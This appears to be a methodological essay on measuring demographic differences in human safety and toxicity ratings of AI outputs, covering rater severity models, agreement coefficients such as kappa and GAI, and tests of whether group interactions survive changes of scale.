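Anchoring vignettes are meant to give researchers a common reference for comparing people's ratings. Everyone rates a few short, standard cases along with the material being studied, and the researcher interprets each person's ratings relative to those cases. Suppose one rater gives a mild insult a 1, a clear threat a 3 and a chatbot's reply a 3, while a second rater gives them 2, 4 and 3. Both rate the reply 3, but the first considers it as bad as the threat and the second considers it less bad.

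The method assumes that people use the same thresholds for the vignettes as for everything else, and that different groups see the same amount of harm in each vignette. The second assumption is doubtful in safety research, where groups may disagree about how harmful a conversation is. The "lynching tree" conversation would therefore be a poor vignette. A recipe error that would make someone ill would be better, but only if people who are strict about food safety are equally strict about slurs.

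### Rater severity in the Measuring Hate Speech data

Rasch models, which come from educational testing, put raters, questions and material on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply a version for several kinds of influence at once to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about 50,070 social media comments. The questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The model is

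log(pₖ/pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of answer k, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the question is to endorse, α is the rater's severity and τₖ is a threshold. Severity has an unexpected meaning here, because a severe rater is one who needs more before choosing a more hateful answer.

This model corrects for raters who are strict or lenient throughout, like those in group C. It has no term for extreme responding, because all raters share the same values of τₖ. An extreme responder's answers should therefore fit the model badly, and researchers in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to change the model.

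The thresholds can also show that people don't use a scale as its designers intended. If τₖ is higher than τₖ₊₁, answer k isn't the most likely answer for any comment. The corpus's creators found that the thresholds for the genocide question were out of order for human raters, and reduced its five answers to two. Treating the original five answers as evenly spaced numbers would be hard to defend for that question.

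Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine language models with the human raters and found that all nine rated comments as more hateful more readily than the median human did. They didn't compare groups of people with each other, but their method can be used to do so because it can include interactions between raters and the people a comment is about. Of 126 such interactions, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models were more inclined to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity would predict, and most were less inclined to do so for comments about gay people.

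Sachdeva and colleagues (2022) had earlier looked for a similar effect in people using item response theory, a wider family of models closely related to Rasch models. They found that human raters label comments differently when the comments target a group the raters identify with. This is an interaction between the rater's identity and the target's identity, so a general tendency to be strict or lenient cannot explain it on the log-odds scale.

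The estimates for the language models depend on the human ratings in another way, because Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's θ at the value that human raters had given it. If those raters underestimated hatred of Muslims, a language model that judged it correctly would appear too ready to flag it.

### Which group responds least to severity

The choice of reference also matters in comparisons between human groups. Mishra and colleagues measured how well each group's 0-to-4 scores for AI-generated images follow the severity of the content. Nobody can observe severity directly, so they used two references instead: yes/no judgments by experts with written guidelines, and the ratings of all the crowd raters outside the group.

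They calculated two measures for each combination of ethnicity, age and gender. Monotonic precision area is high if the proportion of images that are unsafe according to the reference rises clearly from one score to the next. Weighted recall area is, in effect, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision when the experts were the reference, though their weighted recall was similar to other groups'. When the crowd was the reference, Black groups had the lowest values on both measures. Both analyses used the same ratings from each group, so "least responsive to severity" describes how well a group agrees with a particular reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may not reflect what historically marginalized groups see, while the experts'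 guidelines may cover it.

Response styles also affect one of the two measures. The three invented groups from the start of this section have identical impressions, so they should be equally responsive. If half the images are unsafe and the unsafe ones are the severe ones, the measures applied to individual ratings give these results:

| Group | Monotonic precision area | Weighted recall area |
|---|---|---|
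| A (even thresholds) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| B (extreme responding) | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| C (reluctant) | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Different thresholds alone can therefore produce low monotonic precision with nearly normal weighted recall. Mishra and colleagues found this pattern for Latinx and East Asian raters when the experts were the reference. They warn that extreme responding can lower monotonic precision, and recommend checking how each group distributes its scores.

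But a general response style does not explain all their results. For sexual content, Latinx raters had the lowest monotonic precision of the five ethnic groups, 0.34 against 0.41 to 0.45 for the others. For violent content, they ranked second, after White raters, and for bias, they were among the most responsive. Someone who avoids the middle of the scale would presumably do so for every kind of image. The Latinx result for sexual images therefore more likely reflects disagreement with the experts about that content, or a way of using the scale specific to it. A difference in thresholds also does not easily explain the results for Black raters with the crowd as the reference, because their weighted recall was low too.

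These comparisons are less certain than they look. Dividing 630 raters into 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender leaves about 21 people in each. The reported intervals are all within 0.01 of the estimate, which is probably too narrow to account for how much the results would vary if a different 21 people had been recruited.

Mishra and colleagues also analyzed 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Groups that consider religion important had lower monotonic precision, and an earlier analysis of the same data found that religious raters were more likely to give high toxicity scores. Lower thresholds would explain both findings. In the invented example, lowering all of A's thresholds by one unit reduces its monotonic precision as much as raising them does.

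### Numerical models of harmful-language ratings

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examine which kinds of people react differently to which features of a text. They use four datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic language, rated on three- or five-point scales. Their regressions contain hundreds of effects, including interactions between a rater's characteristics and linguistic features such as the number of hateful words. They use a prior that pushes weak and uncertain effects towards zero, and report the effects whose 90% credible intervals still exclude zero.

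The models treat the ratings as evenly spaced numbers with normally distributed noise, a practice that Liddell and Kruschke criticized. Maurer and colleagues also fitted an ordinal probit model, but only to POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were. The two models' estimates had a correlation of about 0.91 across 455 effects. This suggests that the general pattern holds under either model, but a particular interaction might not.

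In POPQUORN, hateful words made little difference to younger people's ratings and more difference to older people's. This interaction could mean that older people react more strongly to such words, or that they use more of the scale. If they use more of the scale, every sign of offensiveness should affect their ratings more, not only hateful words. The model gives each person a separate average, which removes general strictness, but it assumes that people of the same age and background all react equally strongly to a feature. If they don't, the intervals for interactions like this one are too narrow.

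The separate averages make the simple gaps between groups much less certain. Black raters in POPQUORN gave offensiveness ratings 0.18 points higher than the reference group without the separate averages (standard error 0.04) and 0.19 points higher with them (standard error 0.16). The standard error grew because the earlier analysis had treated many ratings from one person as if they came from different people. Once the separate averages were included, none of the demographic gaps in that analysis remained statistically significant.

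Maurer and colleagues also tested whether their results would recur with new raters. They randomly divided the 4,309 raters of the D3CODE toxicity dataset into two halves with similar demographics and fitted the same model to each. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. For example, Egyptian raters reacted differently to abusive words in only one half. Some effects may have failed to recur because each half had too few people to detect them, but a researcher with only one half could not have known which findings to trust.

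Finding the interaction in both halves makes chance a less likely explanation, but does not rule out the rating scale as the cause. Both halves used the same five-step scale and the same numerical model, so an interaction caused by uneven spacing between the steps or by a group's response style would tend to appear in both.

### Sliders and coarser scales

A finer scale does not remove these problems. On PRISM's 100-point slider, one person might score two chatbot replies 90 and 70, while another scores them 55 and 45. Both prefer the same reply, but the first person's scores contribute twice as much to the difference between the replies' averages.

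For their main ranking of chatbots, Kirk and colleagues counted which reply each person scored higher and treated differences of up to about 5 points as ties. This removes differences in general strictness, but people who use a narrow part of the slider still have less influence because more of their comparisons count as ties.

In a different experiment, Kirk and colleagues used the average scores to simulate panels of raters who choose one chatbot for everybody. Panels of 100 White Americans seemed to choose better for the US population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but worse for people who are not White. They compared the panels by stochastic dominance, so the result for the population does not depend on how one values different average scores. It could still change if one stretched part of the slider before averaging the scores.

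Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, used the PRISM scores to test whether the effects of features such as toxicity and reasoning differ by age, gender and ethnicity. They fitted a linear regression to the logarithm of the score, so a difference between 5 and 10 on the slider counts as much as one between 50 and 100.

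They found that people under 45 gave lower scores than older people did to toxic replies and to replies that told a personal story. This kind of claim depends on the logarithm, which measures proportional changes. If both age groups took 20 points off for toxicity, the regression would show a stronger reaction in whichever group gave lower scores to begin with. Repeating the analysis with the raw scores, and with each person's ranking of the replies, would show whether the age difference depends on the transformation.

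Another of their results changes direction with the form of the outcome. More toxic replies had lower scores on average, but higher odds of being the best-rated reply in a conversation. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that a 10-point rise in the probability of toxicity lowers the score by 4.8% and raises the odds by 10.7%. Their coefficients actually imply 6.4% and 7.6%. They divided the percentage effect of a 100-point rise by ten instead of dividing the coefficient by ten before exponentiating.

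The two effects can have opposite signs if people disagree sharply about toxic replies. Suppose 60% of people score a toxic reply 90 and 40% score it 5, while everyone scores a bland reply 50. The toxic reply wins 60% of the comparisons and has the higher average, 56. But the logarithm gives so much weight to the very low scores that the toxic reply's geometric mean is only 28, compared with 50 for the bland one. A group with more of these low scorers would seem to dislike toxicity strongly on the log scale, even if most of its members preferred the toxic reply.

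Ali and colleagues trained language models on toxicity ratings with five, three or two categories. Training reduced toxicity by 0.242 with five categories, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was about 22% larger with five categories than with two.

All three versions came from the same five-point answers, which Ali and colleagues later combined into fewer categories. The experiment therefore shows what a developer loses by discarding detail, not how people would have answered if offered only two options. The binary version also left out the neutral answers. If one group chooses "neutral" more often than another, leaving those answers out reduces its share of the training data, and so its influence on the model, even if the groups differ only in response style.

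Ali and colleagues did not compare the gaps between demographic groups across the three formats. They estimated the gaps with an ordinal model of the five-point answers, which assumes that a group's odds ratio is the same at each of the four steps between answers. The model therefore puts men's odds on toxicity 18% lower than women's both for "agree or strongly agree" and for "strongly agree" alone. Separate regressions at each step would test this assumption. If men were less likely than women to choose "strongly agree" but also less likely to choose "strongly disagree", the gap would come at least partly from differences in how men and women use the ends of the scale.

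## Agreement statistics and how common a label is

The regressions on chatbot safety ratings compare how often different groups call a conversation unsafe. Other researchers ask whether the members of a group agree with each other and with people outside it. Two groups can label the same number of conversations "unsafe" but choose different ones, which a comparison of overall rates would miss. But the usual agreement statistics depend on how common each label is, so they can also create or hide a group difference.

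### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even if the raters share no judgment at all. Two people who each call a random 90% of conversations safe will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Chance-corrected coefficients therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from raters who label independently:

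(observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

Chance-corrected agreement statistics equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, calculates the expected agreement of two raters from each rater's own label frequencies. Krippendorff's alpha pools the raters' frequencies and can handle any number of raters. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure.

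In the next table, pairs of raters in two invented groups agree on 82% of items.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "unsafe" labels | 50% | 10% |
| Both raters say "unsafe" | 41% | 1% |
| Both raters say "safe" | 41% | 81% |
| Raters disagree | 18% | 18% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |

Raters disagree equally often in groups A and B, yet kappa is much higher in A. When one rater in A labels an item "unsafe", the chance that another rater does too rises from 50% to 82%. In B, that chance stays at 10%.

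### A paradox, or the purpose of the correction

*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) discussed kappa's strong dependence on how common a condition is. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) made the problem famous by describing two paradoxes. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives numerical examples of both. In the first, two pairs of raters each agree on 85% of items, but kappa is 0.70 when the labels are balanced and 0.32 when most items are positive. In the second, two pairs each agree on 60% of items, but kappa is 0.13 when the raters call 60% and 70% of items positive, and 0.26 when they call 60% and 30% positive. The pair with the larger difference in rates gets the higher kappa because its raters would agree less often by chance.

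AI researchers still interpret low kappas in opposite ways. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a language model's annotations and agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067. The paper treats this value as deflated by the large majority of "correct" labels. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), which compares language models as evaluators, instead takes low kappas as evidence that high agreement is a product of imbalanced data. The experts' two figures imply that about 92% agreement would be expected by chance. Their labels usually match, but they provide almost no evidence that the experts can agree on which annotations are wrong.

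*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) explains the dispute as a confusion between two questions, how large the error is and how large it is relative to the differences between people. Scales with an error of half a kilogram are good enough for weighing adults, who differ by tens of kilograms, but useless for newborn babies. Raw agreement is an absolute measure and kappa is a relative one. De Vet and colleagues argue that a doctor who wonders whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis needs an absolute measure.

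Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend kappa's correction for chance agreement. If two raters each call 90% of items positive, the lowest possible agreement is 80%. They argue that any reasonable measure must therefore account for the label frequencies as well as the agreement rate.

Their main target is AC1, a popular alternative whose correction uses expected disagreement instead of expected agreement. For the invented groups, AC1 is 0.64 in A and 0.78 in B, so it ranks the group with no association between its raters as more cohesive. The B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend, does the same (0.67 and 0.80). A third alternative, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is 0.64 in both groups. For two labels it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it contains no information about label frequencies. *Assumptions behind Intercoder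 Reliability Indices* counts 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities" among such measures, and another coefficient is unlikely to settle which measure to use.

Vach and Gerke are right that raw agreement alone cannot show whether raters distinguish safe from unsafe items. But kappa also depends on how common a label is, as well as on how much raters' judgments have in common. Suppose any two raters' impressions of harm follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 on the latent scale. If the threshold makes half the labels "unsafe", raw agreement is 67% and kappa is 0.33. If a higher threshold reduces "unsafe" labels to 10%, raw agreement rises to 86% and kappa falls to 0.25. A difference in threshold alone can therefore make one group look more cohesive than another by raw agreement and less cohesive by kappa.

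### How GRASP compares groups

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) presents the most systematic method for comparing agreement within and between groups of people who rate AI conversations. It measures agreement within a group using Krippendorff's alpha and two measures that don't correct for chance, plurality size and negentropy. Plurality size is the average share of raters who give a conversation its most common label, and negentropy rises as the labels concentrate on one answer.

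Their main measure of agreement between groups is cross-replication reliability, or XRR, which Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, introduced. It works like kappa but compares only pairs with one rater from each group, and it keeps each group's own label frequencies. Prabhakaran and colleagues then divide one coefficient by the other to get the group association index:

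GAI = alpha within the group / XRR between the group and everyone else.

A GAI above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders, after the correction for chance.

The significance test shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters, keeps each person's labels together, and recalculates every measure. This permutation test accounts for the relationship between one person's labels. However, it counts only the shuffled values beyond the observed one, in whichever direction the observed value lies, so chance alone produces p < 0.05 about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

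In the first dataset, DICES-350, 104 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but several combinations of ethnicity and gender did.

| Group | Raters | Alpha | XRR | GAI | Plurality size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 0.835 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | 0.745 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | 0.718 |
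| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 0.702 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 0.633 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | 0.716 |
| All White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 | 0.744 |

The GAI differs significantly from what shuffling produces for every group in the table except White raters as a whole, but only the result for White men remains significant after correction for multiple tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize racial and gender diversity when recruiting raters for this task.

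### Which results depend on label frequency

Label frequency could most affect the finding about White raters as a whole. They tie with Asian raters for the lowest alpha of the five ethnic groups but have the highest plurality size, so whether they count as unusually divided or unusually united depends on whether the measure corrects for chance. The problem is milder for White women, who have a significantly low alpha but an ordinary plurality size.

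The results for White men and Asian women are more secure. White men score significantly high on alpha, plurality size and negentropy, and Asian women score significantly low on all three. (One figure caption describes White men as having less agreement than other groups, but they have more according to the published values.) Latine and Black women also score above expectation on all three, though only their alphas are significant.

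Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute White men's cohesion to their choosing "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 in the whole pool. This preference can explain the group's plurality size but not its alpha, because alpha subtracts the agreement that such a preference would produce by chance.

A higher threshold cannot explain White men's GAI of 1.26 either. In a latent model where all raters share the same judgments and White men differ only in having a higher threshold, with rates of 25% and 33%, their GAI would be 0.99. The ratio cancels most of the effect of label frequency when the groups' frequencies are similar. Wong and colleagues also expected that using a shared set of items would avoid the problem, but said that this needed further testing for very imbalanced labels.

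The earlier example, with "unsafe" rates of 50% and 10%, shows why this caution is justified. Suppose the latent correlation between raters from different groups is also 0.5. XRR is then only 0.14, so the GAI is 2.5 for the first group and 1.8 for the second. Both groups would appear to have strong perspectives of their own, even though they differ only in their thresholds.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also use alpha to compare groups' majority votes, and this measure is more vulnerable to differences in how often groups use a label. If one group's majority calls 30% of conversations unsafe, and the other group's majority calls only the worst third of those unsafe, alpha is 0.38 even though the groups don't disagree about which conversations are worse. White men's significantly low agreement with others on this measure could therefore come largely from their lower rate of "unsafe" labels.

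The permutation test cannot rule out such explanations. If a group's members really do say "safe" more often, shuffling the profiles breaks up that pattern, so the test correctly detects that the group is unusual but doesn't show why. Shuffling only among raters with similar overall rates of "unsafe" labels would come closer to isolating agreement.

The test accounts for group size, which matters because small groups tend to look more unanimous. The four multiracial women have a negentropy of 0.470, which is significantly low for a group of four. The 22 Latine raters have almost the same value, 0.467, but it is higher than expected for a group of 22.

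### Consistent groups and distinctive groups

A high GAI can also come from low noise. Wong and colleagues propose a normalized coefficient, XRR/√(alpha₁ × alpha₂). It approximates the correlation between two groups' average labels after removing the inconsistency within each group. In their data on facial expressions in videos, raters in Mexico City and Budapest barely agreed with each other about which faces showed awe (XRR 0.08). But raters within each city barely agreed either (0.12), so the normalized coefficient was 0.69.

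The DICES results change considerably under this normalization. If the alpha of the other raters is about 0.17, judging by the values for men and women, the normalized coefficient is about 0.99 for both Latine women and Black women. They seem to distinguish between the conversations in the same way as everyone else, but more consistently. Latine women have the highest XRR of any group, which means that outsiders agree with them more than with any other group. Their high GAI is therefore a poor reason to expect a different perspective from them. For White men the coefficient is about 0.90, so they may have a somewhat distinctive view, but this estimate is based on nine people.

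The second dataset, D3, contains 4,309 people's ratings of how offensive 4,554 online comments are. Maurer and colleagues also analyzed these people's ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as "offensive". Six of the eight world regions had a GAI significantly above 1, and Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest, at 1.36. These results are better evidence of regional perspectives than the DICES results are of ethnic ones, because each region has more than 500 raters. But the published results don't include how often raters in each region called comments offensive, so readers can't check whether differences in frequency inflated the GAI.

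The largest values in D3 are less reliable. The GAI is 2.23 for people over 50 in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) and 2.17 for people who are neither men nor women. Both are ratios of small numbers, 0.137/0.061 and 0.209/0.096. Subtracting instead of dividing gives 0.076 and 0.113, which reverses their order. The second group has only 41 members, and each person labeled a set of about 35 comments. If the sets were assigned at random, only about six pairs of members labeled the same comments.

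### What to report beside a coefficient

Readers need the label frequencies and the raw agreement to interpret kappa or alpha. They also need the agreement on each label separately, which Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested as a remedy for the paradoxes and de Vet and colleagues prefer to any single number. For "unsafe" labels it is

2a/(2a + b + c),

where a is the number of items that both raters call unsafe, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them does. It is the probability that a second rater will also say "unsafe" when the first has done so. The same formula with "safe" in place of "unsafe" gives the agreement on safe items. In the invented group B, agreement is 10% on "unsafe" and 90% on "safe".

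If the raters in a group all use "unsafe" at the same rate p, their agreement on that label equals p + (1 − p) × kappa. This formula gives approximate figures for the DICES raters if we ignore the "unsure" labels.

| | Whole pool | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "unsafe" labels | 33% | 25% |
| Alpha | about 0.17 | 0.218 |
| Raw agreement | 63% | 71% |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 45% | 41% |
| Agreement on "safe" | 72% | 80% |

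White men agree with each other more than the whole pool does, by both alpha and raw agreement, but all of their extra agreement is on safe conversations. When one of them calls a conversation unsafe, another is slightly less likely to confirm it than a second rater from the whole pool would be. A developer who wants a second opinion on flagged conversations should look at the 41% confirmation rate, which can't be determined from alpha or the GAI.

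## How to test a group claim against changes of scale

If an analyst finds that one group of raters reacts more strongly than another to severe content, they can use six steps to check how much that claim depends on the scale. The invented groups from earlier are an example. Group A calls 10% of benign outputs and 30% of severe outputs unsafe, and group B calls 30% and 60% unsafe. Each rate is based on 1,000 independent labels.

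### Step 1: State the quantity and the decision

The analyst should first write down whether "more sensitive" means extra objections or a shift in latent judgments, and what a developer would do with the answer.

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) explicitly define the quantity they estimate as the average rating in each demographic group. They estimate it by combining a language model's ratings with a small number of human ones. The definition makes clear exactly what would count as an error in the estimate. But one average per group isn't enough to answer a question about severity, which requires at least two.

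A claim about latent judgments also requires a link function relating those judgments to the labels. If we know only that "unsafe" labels become more common as perceived harm rises, then by the standard of *Discourse on measurement* it is not meaningful to say that B's perception of harm rose more than A's.

### Step 2: Tabulate the rates and the contrasts

The analyst then lists the rates with their intervals, in a format like VanderWeele and Knol's, and compares the groups' reactions on each scale.

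| Comparison of B's reaction with A's | Estimate | No interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 10 | 0 | 4.6 to 15.4 |
| Ratio of risk ratios | 0.67 | 1 | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Ratio of odds ratios | 0.91 | 1 | 0.67 to 1.24 |
| Difference in latent shifts (probit) | 0.02 | 0 | −0.15 to 0.20 |

Only the difference in percentage points supports the claim that B is more sensitive.

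With real data, these intervals would be too narrow, because labels from the same rater resemble each other. Resampling whole raters instead of single labels corrects this.

A table without an interaction needs the same checks. *Buy three but get only two* shows that a curved relation between a latent variable and its measurement can hide a real interaction as well as create a false one.

### Step 3: Test for a crossover

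A significant product term does not establish a crossover, as the gender gaps in Homan and colleagues' study showed. Suppose severity raises one group's rate from 40% to 45% and lowers another's from 50% to 45%, with each rate based on 400 independent labels. The interaction of 10 points is significant (p = 0.04), but neither group's change is significant by itself (one-sided p = 0.08 for each). The effect of severity probably differs between the groups, but it may well be zero in one of them.

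An analyst can claim a crossover at the 5% level if one-sided tests at that level find a rise in one group and a fall in the other. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because both must be significant. But that requirement makes a crossover hard to establish. If each test has 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect), both will be significant only 64% of the time.

The analyst should also test the gap between the groups at each level of severity. Unequal noise can reverse the groups' order.

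### Step 4: In larger tables, look for a scale without an interaction

In a two-by-two table without a crossover, some order-preserving scale always removes the interaction. Many datasets have more levels of severity, such as the four that Homan and colleagues used, and the extra levels might rule such a scale out.

With two groups, if severity raises the rate at every step in both groups and B's rate is always above A's, some scale makes the effects of group and severity additive. This follows from a proof by Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, that if the numbers in a two-row table increase along each row and down each column, a table of sums exists with its numbers in the same order.

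*A Short Proof that "Proper = Unit"* (Bogart and West, 1997), a graph theory paper, describes a procedure that yields such a scale. To apply it here, we treat the gap between the groups at each severity level as an interval from A's rate to B's. Then, working upwards from the lowest rate, we stretch or shrink the scale until every interval has length 1, keeping all the endpoints in the same order.

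| | Benign | Debatable | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, rate | 5% | 12% | 30% | 45% |
| Group B, rate | 20% | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| Group A, new scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Group B, new scale | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

The gap between these invented groups grows from 15 to 35 percentage points, but on the new scale it is always 1, so severity affects both groups equally on that scale.

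With three or more groups, the order of the rates can rule out every such scale. The theory behind this is additive conjoint measurement, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. It gives the conditions under which the effects of two factors can add up, given only the order of the outcomes. Here are three invented groups.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
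|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| Group B | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Group C | 30% | 70% | 80% |

No lines cross, because severity raises every group's rate and the groups are in the same order at each level. Now suppose that on some scale each rate is the sum of a group value g and a severity value s. A's rate for moderate content (15%) is below B's for mild content (20%), and B's rate for severe content (60%) is below C's for moderate content (70%), so

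g(A) + s(moderate) < g(B) + s(mild),

g(B) + s(severe) < g(C) + s(moderate).

Adding these inequalities and canceling g(B) and s(moderate), which appear on both sides, gives

g(A) + s(severe) < g(C) + s(mild).

A's rate for severe content should therefore be below C's rate for mild content, but A's is 50% and C's is 30%. This violates a rule called double cancellation, so no order-preserving scale makes the effects in this table additive.

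If the data break the rule, no scale makes all three groups react equally. That does not show which group is most sensitive, because removing any one group leaves the table with two rows again, and some scale makes the remaining two groups react equally.

Sampling error can also produce a violation. With 400 independent labels per rate, one-sided tests support all three inequalities that create this contradiction, and the largest p-value is 0.03. An analyst who found the contradiction by searching the table would need stricter tests.

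Passing the test means little in a small table. Mallows and Vanderbei count 42 possible orders of the cells in a three-by-three table without crossovers, and 36 of them fit an additive scale. The share falls to 295 of 462 for three groups and four levels, and to 6,660 of 24,024 for four groups and four levels. They check a table with linear programming, a standard optimization method, which searches for row and column values whose sums have the same order as the cells.

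Passing the test also does not make the additive scale the correct one. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* points out that data with an additive representation always have non-additive ones too.

### Step 5: Simulate groups that react alike

Most interactions disappear on some scale, so the analyst needs to know whether the observed interaction disappears on a plausible one. One way to test this is to fit a model in which severity has the same latent effect in both groups, generate many artificial datasets from it, and measure the interaction in each.

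For the first example, a logit model without a product term predicts a rise from 10.4% to 29.6% in group A and from 29.6% to 60.4% in group B. In the simulated data, B's rise exceeds A's by 11.6 percentage points on average, and by between 6.2 and 16.9 points in 95% of datasets. The actual difference of 10 points is well inside this range. It differs clearly from zero (p = 0.0003), but we'd expect a difference of about this size if both groups' log-odds rose by the same amount.

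In a two-by-two table, a test of the product term gives much the same answer as simulation. Simulation is more useful when the model includes individual raters, individual conversations and several thresholds, because no simple formula gives the expected interaction. It can also include a floor effect. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* simulates two factors that do not interact, strengthens the floor effect in stages and counts how often each statistical test indicates an interaction. A similar simulation would suit the image ratings from Rastogi and colleagues, which have averages close to the bottom of the scale.

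The curve may also be in the process that produces the outcome rather than in the measurement. *Buy three but get only two* describes a hypothetical five-kilometre race in which early registration adds two training runs a week and having a running partner adds one. Because extra training has diminishing returns, a partner saves five minutes for runners who registered late but only one minute for those who registered early. This interaction would remain even if the times were measured perfectly. For ratings, the simulation might include a step in which raters first have to notice an allusion.

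Even if the data fit the simulation, a latent interaction may still exist. In the example, the interval for the ratio of odds ratios runs from 0.67 to 1.24, so B's odds ratio could be about a third smaller than A's or about a quarter larger.

### Step 6: Change the link, the noise and the thresholds

The analyst should next refit the model with other link functions. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* is a good example because it shows the same interaction on the probability, probit and logit scales.

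Logit and probit are both symmetric, so comparing their results is a weak test. The complementary log-log link approaches 0% slowly and 100% quickly. With this link, the latent shift in the example is 1.22 for group A and 0.94 for group B. With its mirror image, the log-log link, the shifts are 0.65 and 0.86. The difference between groups is significant at the 5% level with both links, but in opposite directions. Data with more levels of severity can help show which link fits best.

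The alternatives also have to be on different scales. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control*, a study of working memory, acknowledges that its main interactions are removable, but concludes that it addresses this concern "convincingly" because means, trimmed means and logarithms of response times gave nearly the same results as medians. But means, trimmed means and medians all summarize times on the same scale, so only the logarithms test a change of scale.

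Letting noise or thresholds differ between groups requires other assumptions.

| What may differ between groups | What the analyst must assume is equal |
|---|---|
| Noise | The effect of at least one feature |
| A shift of all thresholds by the same amount | Noise, and the perceived harm of one anchor item |
| Noise and every threshold | The perceived harm of two anchor items, one clearly worse than the other |

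An anchor item is one that the analyst assumes both groups see in the same way, like the vignettes in survey research. Suppose the anchors are slightly rude replies and clear threats. Group A calls 10% of the rude replies and 90% of the threats unsafe, while group B calls 25% and 75% unsafe. On the probit scale, the anchors are 2.56 units apart for A and 1.35 for B, which implies that B has 1.9 times as much noise. B's shift between benign and severe outputs is 0.78 on the usual scale, which becomes 1.48 in A's units, about twice A's shift of 0.76. If B instead sees less difference between the anchors than A does, this correction creates a false interaction.

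Even a detailed model of the mental process doesn't resolve the question of scale. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* considers a model that estimates how quickly people process information when they decide whether letters form a word. Degraded letters might slow older adults more than adolescents on the model's scale. If the two groups' lines do not cross on a plot, this interaction matters only to the extent that the model's scale has special importance.

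### Designing the comparison in advance

Researchers can prevent some of these disputes by choosing mild items that both groups object to equally often. The group that objects more often to the severe items then reacts more strongly to the change in severity on every order-preserving scale. For example, if both groups start at 20%, and A rises to 40% and B to 50%, no such scale can make A's reaction larger.

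Researchers should find such items with a separate pilot group of raters. If they matched items on the same labels they later analyze, they would select some by luck. For example, if 30% of a group would call a conversation unsafe, there is a 15% chance that at most one of ten raters from that group will do so. The matched items may also be unusual, so the result applies to content on which the groups start out in agreement.

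Equal baselines do not solve the noise problem. If two groups both start at 20% and have the same latent reaction, the one with ordinary noise might rise to 41%, while the one with twice the noise might rise only to 30%. Anchor items and repeated judgments of the same items help with this problem.

### How many raters an interaction needs

According to *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis*, interactions require much larger samples than main effects. This is because an interaction compares two differences, each with its own sampling error. For rates near 50%, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs the following numbers of independent labels to reach 80% power.

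| Effect | Labels behind each of the four rates |
|---|---|
| Average gap of 10 points between groups | about 200 |
| Interaction of 10 points | about 785 |
| Interaction of 5 points | about 3,140 |

An interaction as large as the gap needs four times as many labels, and one half as large needs 16 times as many.

More labels from the same people help only up to a point, because people differ in how they react to severity. Suppose these individual reactions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each rater judges 100 mild and 100 severe conversations. Detecting a 10-point interaction with 80% power then takes about 42 raters in each group. Homan and colleagues' study had 10 Indigenous and 48 White raters. Groups of those sizes would give about 42% power, the same as two groups of 17.

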